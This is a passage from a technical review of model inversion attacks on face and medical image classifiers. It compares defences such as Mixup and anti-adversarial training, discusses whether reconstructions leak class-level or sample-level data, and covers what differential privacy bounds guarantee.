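Resistance can also have sources other than overconfidence. A later version of BiDO trains on extra faces of strangers, which lowers its confidence on strangers from 0.60 to 0.22, but attack accuracy rises only from 49% to 52%. Transfer learning and Trap-MID lower attack accuracy with little or no increase in confidence on strangers.

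#### The cost for recognising strangers

A face classifier used for a door lock or a watchlist has to reject strangers, usually by requiring a minimum confidence. Zhang and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it accepted 95% of photographs of known people. At these thresholds, the undefended classifier accepted 19% of strangers, compared with 23% for BiDO, 28% for random erasing and 98% for negative label smoothing.

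The 98% depends heavily on the threshold. Under negative label smoothing, the model gives a known person's photograph higher confidence than a stranger's in 94% of comparisons, about the same as with no defence. An owner willing to reject a few more known people could therefore probably reject most strangers, but would need to set the threshold using photographs of both groups.

### Is Mixup a better defence?

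Zhang and colleagues recommend Mixup, a common training method that blends pairs of photographs and their labels. If a training image is 70% Alice and 30% Bob, its label is 0.7 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob. On FaceScrub, Mixup lowered the accuracy of the PPA attack from 85.9% to 10.9%. The classifier's test accuracy fell by less than two points, and its confidence on strangers dropped to 0.27. Attack accuracy was lowest with Mixup in seven of eight comparisons. Softening the labels without blending the images gave no protection, with attack accuracy at 86.3%.

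These tests used only the attacks' published settings. When Smith and colleagues adapted PPA, its accuracy against Mixup rose from 48.8% to 90.6% on FaceScrub and from 25.6% to 66.8% on CelebA. The CelebA result is almost the same as with no defence.

The two groups tested different strengths of Mixup. Mixup draws its blending proportions from a Beta distribution, whose parameter Zhang and colleagues set to 2.5 and Smith and colleagues set to 0.4. About half of the blends are at least 90% one photograph at 0.4, compared with only about 3% at 2.5, where the classifier trains almost entirely on heavily mixed faces. The stronger version may resist the adapted attack better, but neither group tested this.

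I would not rely on the 10.9% attack accuracy as evidence of privacy yet. Zhang and colleagues report that under Mixup the attack's gradients were weaker and its images stayed further from the target, but a failed search would produce the same signs. Mixup also improves the model's behaviour on people outside its training data, and that advantage does not depend on how well the attack works.

### Does adversarial robustness predict leakage?

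Torp and colleagues propose estimating leakage from a classifier's adversarial robustness, which would be easier for auditors than running an inversion attack. Adversarial robustness is the share of test photographs that the classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered every pixel by up to a small amount $\epsilon$. They reason that the robust features, which survive small alterations, are also the ones an inversion attack can reconstruct.

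They fitted a regression to undefended classifiers and ones defended with MID, BiDO or transfer learning:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mu) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 R_{0.0025} + \beta_3 R_{0.0005} + \beta_4 R_{0.00001}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted attack accuracy, $A$ is ordinary test accuracy and $R_\epsilon$ is accuracy after alterations of size $\epsilon$, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The fit was very close, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.95 (1 is perfect) and an average error of about four points. But a close fit is not very surprising when five coefficients are fitted to only 18 classifiers.

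#### Training a classifier to be less robust

Torp and colleagues then lowered robustness on purpose, with a method called anti-adversarial training (AT-AT). For a photograph of Bob, the method finds an invisible alteration that pushes the network towards the answer "Alice". Ordinary adversarial training would teach the network to keep answering "Bob". AT-AT teaches it to answer "Alice", so that it learns to use the invisible pattern. The objective is

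$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \min_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y')\Big],$$

where $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $L$ is the classification loss, $x$ is the photograph, $y$ is its true label, $\delta$ is the alteration, $y'$ is a randomly chosen wrong label, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

They trained ten ResNet-152 classifiers on FaceScrub and randomly assigned five of them to AT-AT. Attack accuracy was 84% without AT-AT and 6.5% with it. Smith and colleagues' adapted attacks reached only about 6% accuracy on their own AT-AT model, so AT-AT's resistance is better supported than that of the other methods. But they did not design an attack specifically for AT-AT, and such an attack might do better.

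AT-AT also makes a classifier extremely fragile. In Smith and colleagues' tests, alterations of size 0.0005 reduced its accuracy from 94% to zero, while the undefended classifier kept 85%. At a size of 0.031, even the undefended classifier got every photograph wrong. The smaller alterations are about an eighth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so saving the picture would round them away. How much the added fragility matters in practice therefore depends on whether an attacker can feed unrounded values into the model.

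#### The fit on other defences

Torp and colleagues did not expect their regression to work for defences that disrupt the attack's gradients. Smith and colleagues applied the regression to 32 other classifiers, including ones trained with negative label smoothing, Trap-MID and Mixup, and it predicted their leakage badly. They then refitted it to 16 of their own classifiers and tested it on the same 32.

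| Coefficients | Attack | Evaluation classifier | Pseudo-$R^2$ on the 32 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Published settings | Standard | 0.32 | 34 points |
| Refitted | Published settings | Standard | 0.60 | 28 points |
| Refitted | Strongest setting | Standard | 0.66 | 21 points |
| Refitted | Published settings | Robust | 0.70 | 16 points |
| Refitted | Strongest setting | Robust | 0.74 | 16 points |

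Adapted attacks improve the fit, which supports the idea that failed searches obscured part of the pattern. However, refitting the coefficients or using a different evaluation classifier changes the pseudo-$R^2$ more.

The coefficients also change. The coefficient for test accuracy is close to zero in the published regression (−0.2) but is by far the largest in the version for adapted attacks and the standard evaluation classifier (11.0). That version may therefore predict leakage largely from the classifier's accuracy. Some individual models also don't fit the pattern. On FaceScrub, alterations of size 0.0005 reduce the accuracy of Trap-MID, transfer learning and AT-AT to zero, yet their leakage under the strongest attack is 87%, 46% and 6% respectively.

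The regression can still help spot suspicious scores. Given the test accuracy and robustness that Zhang and colleagues report for their FaceScrub Mixup model, the version of the regression for adapted attacks and the standard evaluation classifier predicts an attack accuracy of about 83%. Even if that prediction were 20 points too high, the reported 10.9% would be far below it, so the model should be tested with a stronger attack before anyone calls it private.

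### Checking whether the search failed

An auditor should record three quantities throughout each search: the target classifier's confidence in the intended person, the size of the gradient with respect to the latent code, and the FaceNet distance from the current image to the nearest private photograph of that person. An auditor working for the owner can measure this distance, although a real attacker could not.

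| Confidence | Distance | Gradient | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises gradually | Falls | Keeps a steady direction | The search is working |
| Near 1 within a few steps | Hardly changes | Shrinks | The search has saturated early |
| Stays low | Hardly changes | Tiny, or keeps reversing | The search is stuck or unstable |

A low score is substantial evidence of privacy only in the first pattern. The auditor can detect reversals by comparing the gradient's direction at consecutive steps. Struppek and colleagues found that the direction was stable on ordinary classifiers but changed frequently under negative label smoothing, even when they replaced the Poincaré loss with cross-entropy.

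Displaying the pixel gradient as an image can also reveal that an attack's search failed. Smith and colleagues could see eyes, a nose and a mouth in the gradients of the negatively smoothed classifier, even though the published attack recovered only 10.5% of its targets. The absence of a visible face doesn't show that a model is private, since Trap-MID's gradients showed little facial structure and the adapted attack still reached 87.3% accuracy.

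The auditor should then vary the loss and the step size together, and run at least one other attack, such as IF-GMI. For small images, PLG-MI and the repaired KED-MI are good additions. The auditor should also run every setting against an undefended classifier trained on the same photographs, because if a setting fails there, its failure against the defended classifier is little evidence that the defence works. The auditor can choose a setting by its results on 20 people and report its score on others, to guard against a setting that did well by luck. The report should list all the settings tried, including those that recovered nothing.

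## Whether a reconstruction reveals training data or only the class

A correct reconstruction may contain nothing specific to any one training photograph, because the attack searches for an image that fits a class, and the classifier learns the class from what many photographs have in common. Attack accuracy therefore measures class-level leakage, the exposure of what a class looks like in general. Showing sample-level leakage, the exposure of one particular training image, requires different evidence.

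### The objection

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, argued that inversion does not necessarily breach the privacy of the people in the training data. A useful model predicts accurately for people outside its training set because it relies on patterns that hold for the whole population. Anyone with the model can use those patterns to infer things about anyone in that population, whether or not they were in the training set. Training on a different sample would not prevent this, since any accurate model would contain the same patterns.

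Shokri and colleagues conclude that model inversion produces, at best, an average of the features that characterise a class. It does not recover a specific training image or show whether a given image was in the training set. Suppose an owner splits 54 photographs of Alice into two sets of 27 and trains a separate classifier on each. If both classifiers reliably recognise her in new photographs, they have probably learned similar features, and an attack should produce much the same face from either. It would be odd to call that face a leak of the first 27 photographs when a classifier trained on the other 27 should yield much the same result.

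Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues strengthens the objection because it ties leakage to how well the classifier predicts. *DiffMI* similarly argues that a system that can match faces across poses and lighting must also be invertible. The AT-AT classifiers may be an exception, since they stayed accurate while the attacks tried so far recovered only about 6% of their targets.

Shokri and colleagues also ran a pixel search on a CIFAR-10 classifier and got images with no recognisable objects. The search method was partly to blame, because KED-MI later reached 96% attack accuracy on the same dataset. But a recognisable image of an aeroplane does not expose anyone, so KED-MI's higher accuracy does not answer the objection that inversion reveals only the class.

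### When the class is one person

Shokri and colleagues make an exception for face recognition. All the images in a class show the same person, so an average of their features is recognisable as that person.

The general argument fails for face classifiers because the population is different. In the warfarin study, the population was patients, and the link between a gene and a dose was a scientific fact about all of them. For a classifier that recognizes Alice, the population is photographs of her. The link between her name and her face is a fact about one person, and the classifier contains it only because the training set includes her photographs. A general picture of her is therefore private information, even if it matches none of those photographs.

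Chest X-rays are the opposite case, since the test by Zhang and colleagues averaged more than 1,400 X-rays per class. A good reconstruction shows signs of a disease that many patients share, and Li and colleagues point out that such an image contains only public knowledge about the disease. The private information is in the individual X-rays, so GMI's 71% attack accuracy on this classifier is very weak evidence that the attack revealed anything about the patients.

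Many classes fall between these extremes. If a rare-disease class contains X-rays of only three patients, a typical image of the class may closely resemble one patient's X-ray. An auditor should therefore count the people who contributed to each class as well as the images.

### Measuring leakage image by image

Li and colleagues designed a score for sample-level leakage, the Diversity and Distance Composite Score (DDCS). It starts by matching each reconstruction to the nearest training image. Let $S_i$ be the set of distances between training image $i$ and the reconstructions matched to it. With $|D|$ training images,

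$$\text{DDCS}_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i:\,S_i \neq \emptyset} \frac{1}{\min(S_i) + c}.$$

A training image with no match adds zero. The constant $c$ keeps the score bounded when a distance is close to zero. A second version, DDCS$_{\text{avg}}$, uses the average of $S_i$ instead of the minimum. The distance is LPIPS, which compares two images by their features in a trained network and matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do.

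Suppose Alice has five training photographs, $c$ is 1, and an attack produces five reconstructions. If all five are nearest to the same photograph, at a distance of 0.25, that photograph adds $1/1.25 = 0.8$ and the others add nothing, so the DDCS is 0.16. If each reconstruction is nearest to a different photograph at the same distance, the DDCS is 0.8. In both cases, attack accuracy could be 100% and the average KNN distance would be the same, because KNN distance is averaged over reconstructions, while DDCS is averaged over training images.

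To show how much attack accuracy can miss, Li and colleagues scored a fixed number of real training images from each class as if they were reconstructions. Accuracy was close to 100% even with few images per class, while DDCS rose as they added more. Their face dataset, UMDFaces, had 50,981 training images of 1,000 people. With $c = 1$, exact copies of one image per person would give a DDCS of about 0.02, because 98% of the training images would have no match.

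They then tested PPA, a version of PPA that trains its generator with KED-MI's entropy loss, and an attack of their own. Their attack adds a second generator, trained with a modified entropy loss that causes fewer artifacts, and pools the reconstructions from both generators. They did not run GMI, VMI or the complete KED-MI.

| Target classifier | Attack | Attack accuracy | Coverage | DDCS (best) |
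|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, faces | PPA with entropy loss | 50% | 16% | 0.43 |
| VGG16, faces | PPA | 98% | 32% | 0.52 |
| VGG16, faces | Li and colleagues | 98% | 39% | 0.71 |
| AlexNet, faces | PPA with entropy loss | 17% | 15% | 0.40 |
| AlexNet, faces | PPA | 54% | 30% | 0.48 |
| AlexNet, faces | Li and colleagues | 54% | 37% | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50, dog breeds | PPA with entropy loss | 14% | 0.1% | 0.15 |
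| ResNet-50, dog breeds | PPA | 53% | 7% | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50, dog breeds | Li and colleagues | 52% | 9% | 0.26 |

PPA's accuracy is almost twice as high on VGG16 as on AlexNet, but its coverage is nearly the same on both. Even at 98% accuracy, about two thirds of the training photographs have no close reconstruction. Li and colleagues found that the unmatched images usually have more complex features. They suggest that an owner could use the matches to find vulnerable images, then alter those images or leave them out of training.

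The paper's own attack has the highest DDCS in every case, but pooling may explain part of the gain. DDCS rises with the number of reconstructions, so the comparison is fair only if every attack produced the same number.

DDCS also counts incidental resemblance to training images. On AlexNet, the entropy-loss attack shows the wrong person 83% of the time but still scores 0.40, compared with 0.48 for PPA. Every reconstruction has a nearest training image, however poor the match, so a failed picture of Alice can be matched to a photograph of Bob. Random faces from the generator would also get a positive score. A high DDCS is therefore not evidence that the classifier memorised the matched photographs. Evidence of memorisation would require the reconstructions to be closer to the training photographs than to other photographs of the same people.

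### Three experiments on memorisation

Torp and colleagues tested whether the success of an inversion attack depends on how much the classifier retains about its training images. They attacked FaceScrub classifiers, mainly with PPA.

#### Defences and statistical dependence

The usual measure of the dependence that BiDO tries to reduce, between an image $X$ and the network's internal features $Z$, is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC),

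$$\text{HSIC}(X, Z) = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}[\phi(X)\psi(Z)^\top] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(X)]\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(Z)]^\top \big\rVert_{\text{HS}}^2,$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ are fixed transformations of the image and the features. It is a kind of squared covariance, and it is zero if the two are independent. The table gives HSIC at four successive points in a ResNet-152.

| Training of the target | Attack accuracy | HSIC, from early to late layers |
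|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88% | 71.7, 72.3, 72.7, 72.7 |
| BiDO | 78% | 73.7, 73.7, 73.7, 73.6 |
| Transfer learning | 19% | 71.7, 72.5, 72.9, 72.6 |
| Negative label smoothing | 16% | 71.6, 72.3, 72.3, 73.6 |
| BiDO with other weights | 82% | 2.2, 1.3, 9.3, 71.8 |

The defences that most reduced attack accuracy left HSIC almost unchanged. When Torp and colleagues changed BiDO's weights so that HSIC did fall in the first three places, the attack still succeeded 82% of the time.

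This is good evidence against HSIC as a measure of inversion risk, but weaker evidence about dependence itself. Each block of the network computes its output from the previous block's output, so a later block cannot contain information about the image that an earlier one lacks. Yet HSIC in the last row rises from 1.3 to 71.8, so it cannot be measuring the amount of information, and a defence might reduce that amount without changing HSIC.

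#### Shuffled labels

In the second experiment, Torp and colleagues assigned the training labels at random, so the network could fit them only by memorising individual photographs. A ResNet-152 still reached 99.6% accuracy on its training set, but only 0.1% on test photographs. PPA failed against it, with an average FaceNet distance of 1.25, compared with 0.77 for the normally trained network. A ResNet-18 gave nearly the same result.

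Memorisation is not enough for this kind of attack to work. When labels are shuffled, each class is a random collection of photographs of different people, so the attack has no common face to find, even though the classifier has memorised the photographs. Those photographs may still be vulnerable to other methods. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) cites several attacks that reconstruct training images directly from a classifier's parameters.

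#### Deleted pixels

In the third experiment, the network had very little of each photograph to memorise. Torp and colleagues first put a layer in front of the network that multiplies every pixel by a weight, and trained it with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero, leaving a fixed pattern of useful pixel positions. They then blanked out all other positions in every training photograph and trained a new network on what remained.

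The new ResNet-152 reached 91.0% test accuracy, although it trained without 97.8% of the pixels. The fairest comparison is with an ordinary network whose training was stopped early, at 91.7%.

| Target classifier | Pixels deleted | Test accuracy | PPA | IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, stopped early | 0% | 91.7% | 63% | 89% |
| ResNet-152 | 97.8% | 91.0% | 59% | 86% |
| ResNet-18, stopped early | 0% | 89.0% | 62% | 90% |
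| ResNet-18 | 97.2% | 89.2% | 55% | 80% |

Deleting the pixels gave little protection on ResNet-152 and somewhat more on ResNet-18. The network had no access to the deleted pixels, so it cannot have leaked them. The generator must have filled them in using public knowledge of how faces look.

That is less surprising than it may seem, because removing 97.8% of the pixels from a 224-by-224 image still leaves about 1,100 of its 50,176, as many as in a 33-by-33 thumbnail. Neighbouring pixels in a face are similar, and the selection procedure kept positions that help to tell people apart, so the remaining pixels may well contain most of what distinguishes Alice.

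The result also exposes a gap in one family of privacy bounds. These bounds limit how precisely an attacker can estimate the training data, but they cover only unbiased estimators, whose errors average out to zero whatever the true image is. The deleted pixels have no effect on the network, so no unbiased estimator of them exists, and they count as perfectly private under these bounds. The bounds do not cover a generator, which is a strongly biased estimator because it always returns a plausible face.

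The second and third experiments show that an attack can fail against a network that memorised its photographs and succeed against one that had almost no pixels to memorise. This supports Shokri and colleagues' view that inversion recovers the class. The experiments do not show whether a reconstruction from an ordinary classifier also contains some details of particular training photographs, because none of the three compares those photographs with others of the same person.

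### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much one training record can change the outcome of training. Let $M$ be a randomised training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of possible outcomes $O$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

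Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a tiny $\delta$, adding or removing one photograph makes any outcome of training at most about 11% more likely, so an attacker can hardly tell whether that photograph was in the training set. The usual way to get this guarantee is DP-SGD, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise at every training step.

The definition does not limit what the network learns from many records together. The network can learn the shape of a 3 from 7,000 handwritten examples without depending much on any one of them. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey.

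#### GMI on private digit classifiers

Zhang and colleagues could not train useful face classifiers with differential privacy, so they tested GMI on handwritten digits. They trained small networks on the digits 0 to 4, both without noise and with $\varepsilon$ set to 9.89, 4.94, 0.98 and 0.10, and used the digits 5 to 9 as public data. The attacker had 640 private images with the centre blocked out and tried five starting codes for each.

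Even under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, GMI's attack accuracy stayed above that of the inpainting baseline, which fills in the centre of the image from public data alone. Stronger privacy did not reliably reduce GMI's accuracy, and tightening $\varepsilon$ from about 1 to 0.1 raised it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that limiting the influence of single images may push the network towards features common to the whole class, which the attack relies on.

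The test shows that a strict guarantee for single records does not prevent class-level leakage. However, each digit has about 7,000 images, and its general shape is not private. Alice has only about 27 photographs, and a guarantee for one of them weakens when applied to all of them. Ignoring $\delta$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for one photograph becomes 2.7 for all 27, which allows some outcomes to be 15 times more likely with her photographs than without them. At $\varepsilon = 1$, that factor is about 500 billion.

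An owner could instead require a small $\varepsilon$ for all of Alice's photographs at once. Training would then have to produce nearly the same distribution of networks with or without her photographs. But a network trained without them cannot recognise her, so a guarantee strict enough to hide her face would also prevent the classifier from recognising her.

#### A test on faces

In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers with DP-SGD on images of 1,000 people from CelebA, then targeted 100 of those people with BREP-MI, an attack that uses only the classifier's predicted label.

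| Training | Classifier accuracy | Attack accuracy | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 73% | – |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 97.3% | 44% | 115 million |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% | At least 3.25 million |

The noise clearly hindered this attack, but with $\varepsilon$ in the millions, the formal guarantee is meaningless, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. The protection is only empirical, and a different attack might overcome it. The classifier accuracies may also be too high. They come from one photograph per person, and a score of 100% on CelebA suggests those photographs were in the training set.

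### Later bounds on reconstruction

Recent theory asks how accurately an attacker could reconstruct one record, which can be much harder than detecting its presence. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues consider an attacker who knows every training record except one. They measure privacy by $\rho$, which, like $\varepsilon$, is smaller for stronger privacy. A $\rho$ of about 1 corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 8 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. If the unknown record $x$ has $d$ numbers and the attacker's estimate is $\hat x$, they prove that

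$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2} \ge \frac{1}{2\pi e}\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{d}\big(h(x') - \rho\big)\right).$$

Here $x'$ is the record rescaled to a standard size, and $h(x')$ is its differential entropy, a measure of how uncertain the attacker is before seeing the model. If the numbers are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the right-hand side is $e^{-2\rho/d}$.

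For a 64-by-64 colour image, $d$ is 12,288. With $\rho = 100$, the attacker's error would be at least 98% of the error from guessing the average image, so the model would hardly help. But the pixels of a face are far from independent. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues show that for data confined to $s$ dimensions, $s$ replaces $d$. If 100 numbers were enough to describe a face, as in a simple generator, the same $\rho$ would guarantee an error of only about 14% of that baseline. Their attack on private linear regression succeeds once $\rho$ is well above the dimension, so the limit is close to the real threshold for that task.

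This bound applies to a single record and assumes that the record is independent of the others. Alice's photographs are not independent, and an attacker who already has 26 of them knows what she looks like. The bound can therefore protect an unusual detail in the 27th photograph, such as a hospital gown, but it does not protect her face.

*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) notes that earlier reconstruction bounds depend on the easiest record to guess, which may be far from what a real attack achieves without the model. It computes a baseline for the specific attack instead. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) compares the attacker's best error with the error possible from the data distribution alone. A ratio of one between them means that training revealed nothing extra.

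### Comparisons that support a claim about training data

The public-data baseline, already needed for attack accuracy, also tests whether the information came from the classifier. If the class is a disease, the baseline should include published images of that disease, because an attack that does no better than those images has revealed nothing new about the disease.

An auditor needs held-out photographs of the same people to show that an attack exposes particular training photographs. Before training, the auditor randomly splits each person's photographs into two equal halves, keeping near-duplicates together, and trains the classifier on one half. After the attack, the auditor compares each reconstruction with both halves and finds the closest photograph of that person. If the attack recovers only the person's general appearance, the closest photograph should come from the training half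 about 50% of the time. With one reconstruction for each of 1,000 people, 520 matches to the training half could easily be chance, but 600 would be strong evidence that the attack leaks information specific to the training photographs.

The two halves must contain the same number of photographs, because the nearest of 27 is usually closer to a reconstruction than the nearest of three. The network used to measure distance should be trained on neither half, which rules out the usual evaluation classifier. Training a second classifier on the other half and repeating the attack would show whether reconstructions are closer to whichever half was used for training or just to the half with more typical photographs.

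An auditor can test whether Alice's data made the difference by retraining the model without it and repeating the attack. In a face classifier, removing her photographs leaves her class empty, so the auditor can replace them with photographs of a stranger. The new reconstructions should resemble Alice no more often than the public-data baseline does. If they still match her, the score reflects the generator or a lenient evaluation classifier.

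A disease classifier still has the same classes after one patient's X-rays are removed from its training data. An auditor can therefore divide the patients at random into two groups, train several classifiers on each group, and measure how close the reconstructions from each classifier come to each patient's X-rays. Each patient is in the training data for only one group's classifiers, and the repeated training runs show how much the distance varies by chance. If the reconstructions are no closer to a patient's X-rays when that patient was in the training data, the attack has recovered the general appearance of the disease and nothing specific to the patient.
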